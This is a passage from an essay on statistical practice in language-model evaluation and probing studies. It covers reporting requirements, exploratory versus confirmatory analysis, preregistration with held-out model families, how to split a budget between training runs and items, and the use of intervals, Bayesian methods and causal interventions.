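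- Every exclusion, with the results both with and without the excluded models. Readers can then judge how much the conclusion depends on the exclusion, as it did when Chaudhary and colleagues left out Qwen.
- The kind and number of seeds. "Five seeds" could mean five splits of the items, five probes, five fine-tuning runs or five full training runs, and only full training runs support a claim about the recipe.
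- How the researchers chose the layer, from how many layers, and on which items. Without this, readers can't tell whether the search has inflated the score.
- The number of concepts and measures tried. One perfect rise over four sizes means little if the researchers tried twenty concepts.
- The exact p-value beside the smallest attainable one. A one-sided p-value of 0.17 means a perfect rise over three sizes, but a rise with one reversal over four.
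- Intervals that name the variation they cover. An interval for new items can be much narrower than one for new training runs.
- Raw scores for every item, layer and run. Noël could discover that one published Qwen score was hard to reproduce because the earlier studies had released their files.

Raw scores also let others make comparisons that the original researchers did not. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, used results for individual questions to compare more than 100,000 pairs of models. Wang points out that one error bar per model can't generally show whether two models differ, because the error of a difference depends on how often both models succeed on the same questions.

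A conference checklist, reprinted in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), asks researchers to state which factors their error bars capture, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show the standard deviation or the standard error. With ten training runs, the standard deviation is more than three times the standard error, so an unlabelled bar could mislead readers badly. But researchers could meet these requirements with a clearly labelled interval over items and still make a claim about training recipes, so someone also needs to compare the label with the claim.

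The choice of interval matters more for some tasks than for others. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed, using tests that account for the choice of questions. Significant differences were less common than chance would produce on the HellaSwag benchmark, but more common on NQ. On NQ, an interval that accounts only for the choice of questions would therefore have been too narrow for a claim about retraining.

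### Exploratory and confirmatory results

Exploratory work looks for a pattern, and confirmatory work tests for one the researcher has already described. A p-value loses its usual meaning if the researcher formed the hypothesis from the same data used to test it. A researcher who notices a rise in four models and then tests for a rise in those models has done only exploratory work.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends three separate sets of items for testing what models can do. Evaluators explore with two to five items, tune their methods on 70 to 80 percent of the items, and keep the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final result. The Network, a body of nine countries and the European Union, describes tuning on the final set as one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

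The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of items usually matters more. In the example with 400 items, a final set of 20 percent would contain 80 items, and an accuracy near 70 percent on those items would have a standard error of about five percentage points. A researcher who needs the other items only to train a probe and choose a layer may do better with a larger final set.

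Separate items are not enough to confirm a trend across sizes, because the models are still the same. The researcher has to hold out a model size or, preferably, a whole family:

1. Use the first family to settle the prompts, the probe, the rule for choosing a layer and the measure of size.
2. Name the held-out models and write down the prediction, the test, the cut-off and the rules for excluding a model.
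3. Publish the plan with a date before running any held-out model.
4. Run the analysis once and report the result, whatever it is.

The International Network describes preregistration as best practice for AI evaluations. In its version, evaluators also review and approve the planned experiments and a draft of the results report before they start working with the model. Developers' regular releases make preregistration easier, because a researcher can register a prediction about a model family that doesn't exist yet, and nobody can suspect that they have already seen its scores.

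The prediction has to be one that could fail. A straight line fitted to the four scores in the example predicts 0.735 for a 16-billion-parameter model, but the 95 percent prediction interval runs from 0.54 to 0.93, so almost any result would fit. Predicting that the new model will score higher than the other four is more specific, but it would come true one time in five if size made no difference.

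A new family of models in five sizes gives a better test. The researcher could predict that scores will rise with size, allowing at most one swap between neighboring sizes. Five of the 120 possible orders fit that prediction, so it would come true by chance 4.2 percent of the time. If it held, it would be good evidence of a trend in the new family. A failed prediction would count against a general law, but the first family's trend might still be real, since the two developers may have trained their models differently.

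### Spending a fixed budget

The International Network advises evaluators to choose the number of items with power analysis, but leaves open what those with limited resources should prioritise. In probing studies, what to prioritise depends on the claim.

For a claim about one training recipe at one size, the variance formula shows how to divide the money. Let c_run be the cost of a training run and c_item the cost of writing and labelling an item. The standard error is smallest when

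n/R = (σ_item/σ_run)·√(c_run/c_item),

where R is the number of runs and n is the number of items shared by all of them. Suppose that σ_item is 48 percentage points, σ_run is three points and a training run of a small model costs as much as 400 items. The best ratio is then 320 items per run. The table shows three ways to spend a budget worth 4,000 items, ignoring the small cost of running the models on the items.

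| Training runs | Items | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 1,600 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 400 | 2.6 |

A researcher making a claim about model size also has to decide which sizes to train. They could spread twelve runs evenly over four equally spaced sizes or divide them between the smallest and the largest. If accuracy follows a straight line, using only the two extremes reduces the slope's standard error by about 25 percent, but it can't reveal a reversal in between. That design therefore suits a study of whether scores rise overall, but a study of the trend's shape also needs sizes in between.

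Training a model with eight times the parameters on the same text takes about eight times as much compute. If the variation between runs is the same at both sizes, the most precise comparison for a given compute budget uses about √8, or 2.8, runs of the small model for each run of the large one.

A researcher who can't train models should probe released families. To test whether scores generally rise with model size, probing the smallest and largest models in five families is more useful than probing ten sizes of one family. This comparison needs no retraining, because each family counts as one observation and a lucky or unlucky training run is as likely to create a fall as a rise. However, two models are not enough to support a claim about a single family.

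Using the same items for every model takes little extra work and makes comparisons more precise. Wang gives the example of two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. The difference between them must be about 11 percentage points to be significant if the comparison ignores that both models answered the same questions, and about eight points if it pairs their results by question. Also averaging over repeated answers to each question lowers this to two to four points. Repetition helps a probing study only if the probe is applied to text that the model generates at random, since the activations for a fixed prompt don't vary.

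### Are significance tests necessary?

Some researchers prefer intervals to p-values because an interval shows both the size of an effect and the uncertainty about it. For the four invented scores, the slope is 0.031 per doubling of model size, with a 95 percent interval from −0.025 to 0.087. This interval is more informative than p = 0.17 because it shows that the data are consistent with a substantial rise, no change or a small fall.

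But this interval rests on the same assumptions as the t-test for a slope, because a standard two-sided test at the 5 percent level rejects the null hypothesis exactly when the matching 95 percent interval excludes the null value (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*). Four scores are too few to confirm those assumptions.

Bowyer and colleagues object to using the usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations with 100 items, 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95 percent. If a probe gets all 20 items right, the usual interval runs from 100 to 100 percent, while Wilson's method, one of those they recommend, gives 84 to 100 percent. Better formulas correct for having few items, but they can't account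 for variation between training runs when a study has only one run per model size.

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what is plausible before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it. It can then give the probability that one model is better than another, which a p-value can't. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior for accuracy, so every value is equally plausible at the start. With s successes in N items, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + N − s), and the prior has little influence once N reaches a few hundred.

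A Bayesian analysis can also use outside evidence, such as the spread between runs in *PolyPythias*. With few models, that evidence can determine the result. In the invented example, suppose the researcher wants the probability that the training recipe gives higher average accuracy at eight billion parameters than at one billion. With a flat prior on the difference, the probability is 99.9 percent if the standard deviation between runs is one point, and 92 percent if it is five points. With one run per size, the researcher can't tell which standard deviation is right, so it is more honest to report the probability for a range of them.

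NIST recommends considering mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each system together. In an evaluation of 22 language models on three benchmarks, they gave more precise results than simple averages but required more assumptions. A similar model could estimate how much a trend varies between model families, but three families provide far less information about that variation than 22 models answering many questions provide about the questions.

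Other researchers argue that tests are unnecessary when an effect is large. On this view, no p-value is needed to show that probe accuracy rose in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, where it nearly quadrupled. Wang makes the related point that if a model solved an important open problem, nobody would object that the sample size was one. A single success would be convincing because it would be so unlikely to happen by chance.

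In a trend across sizes, a difference is "large" only if it is large compared with the variation between training runs. The 11-point difference in the example is more than three standard errors if the items are the only source of error, but the 95 percent interval would include zero if the standard deviation between runs were above about 3.2 points. For gender bias in BERT, even a difference of 0.5 between two individual models might be due to the seed.

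Causal interventions can test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, which a probe score can't. If shifting activations along a probe's direction changes a model's answers in the predicted way, and shifting them along random directions doesn't, the direction affects the model's behaviour. A correlation between the labels and prompt length, for example, would not produce that result by itself. A large and specific effect of this kind is better evidence that one particular model uses the information than any p-value for the probe.

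Whether the finding applies to other models is a separate question. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, notes that interventions can validate hypotheses about a network's circuits, but that there is no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation generalizes. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that relying on unstable single estimates can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety. A researcher who repeats an intervention at four model sizes gets four effect sizes, each from one training run. If the effect increases with each step up in model size, the one-sided p-value is 1/24, the same as for four probe scores in perfect order.
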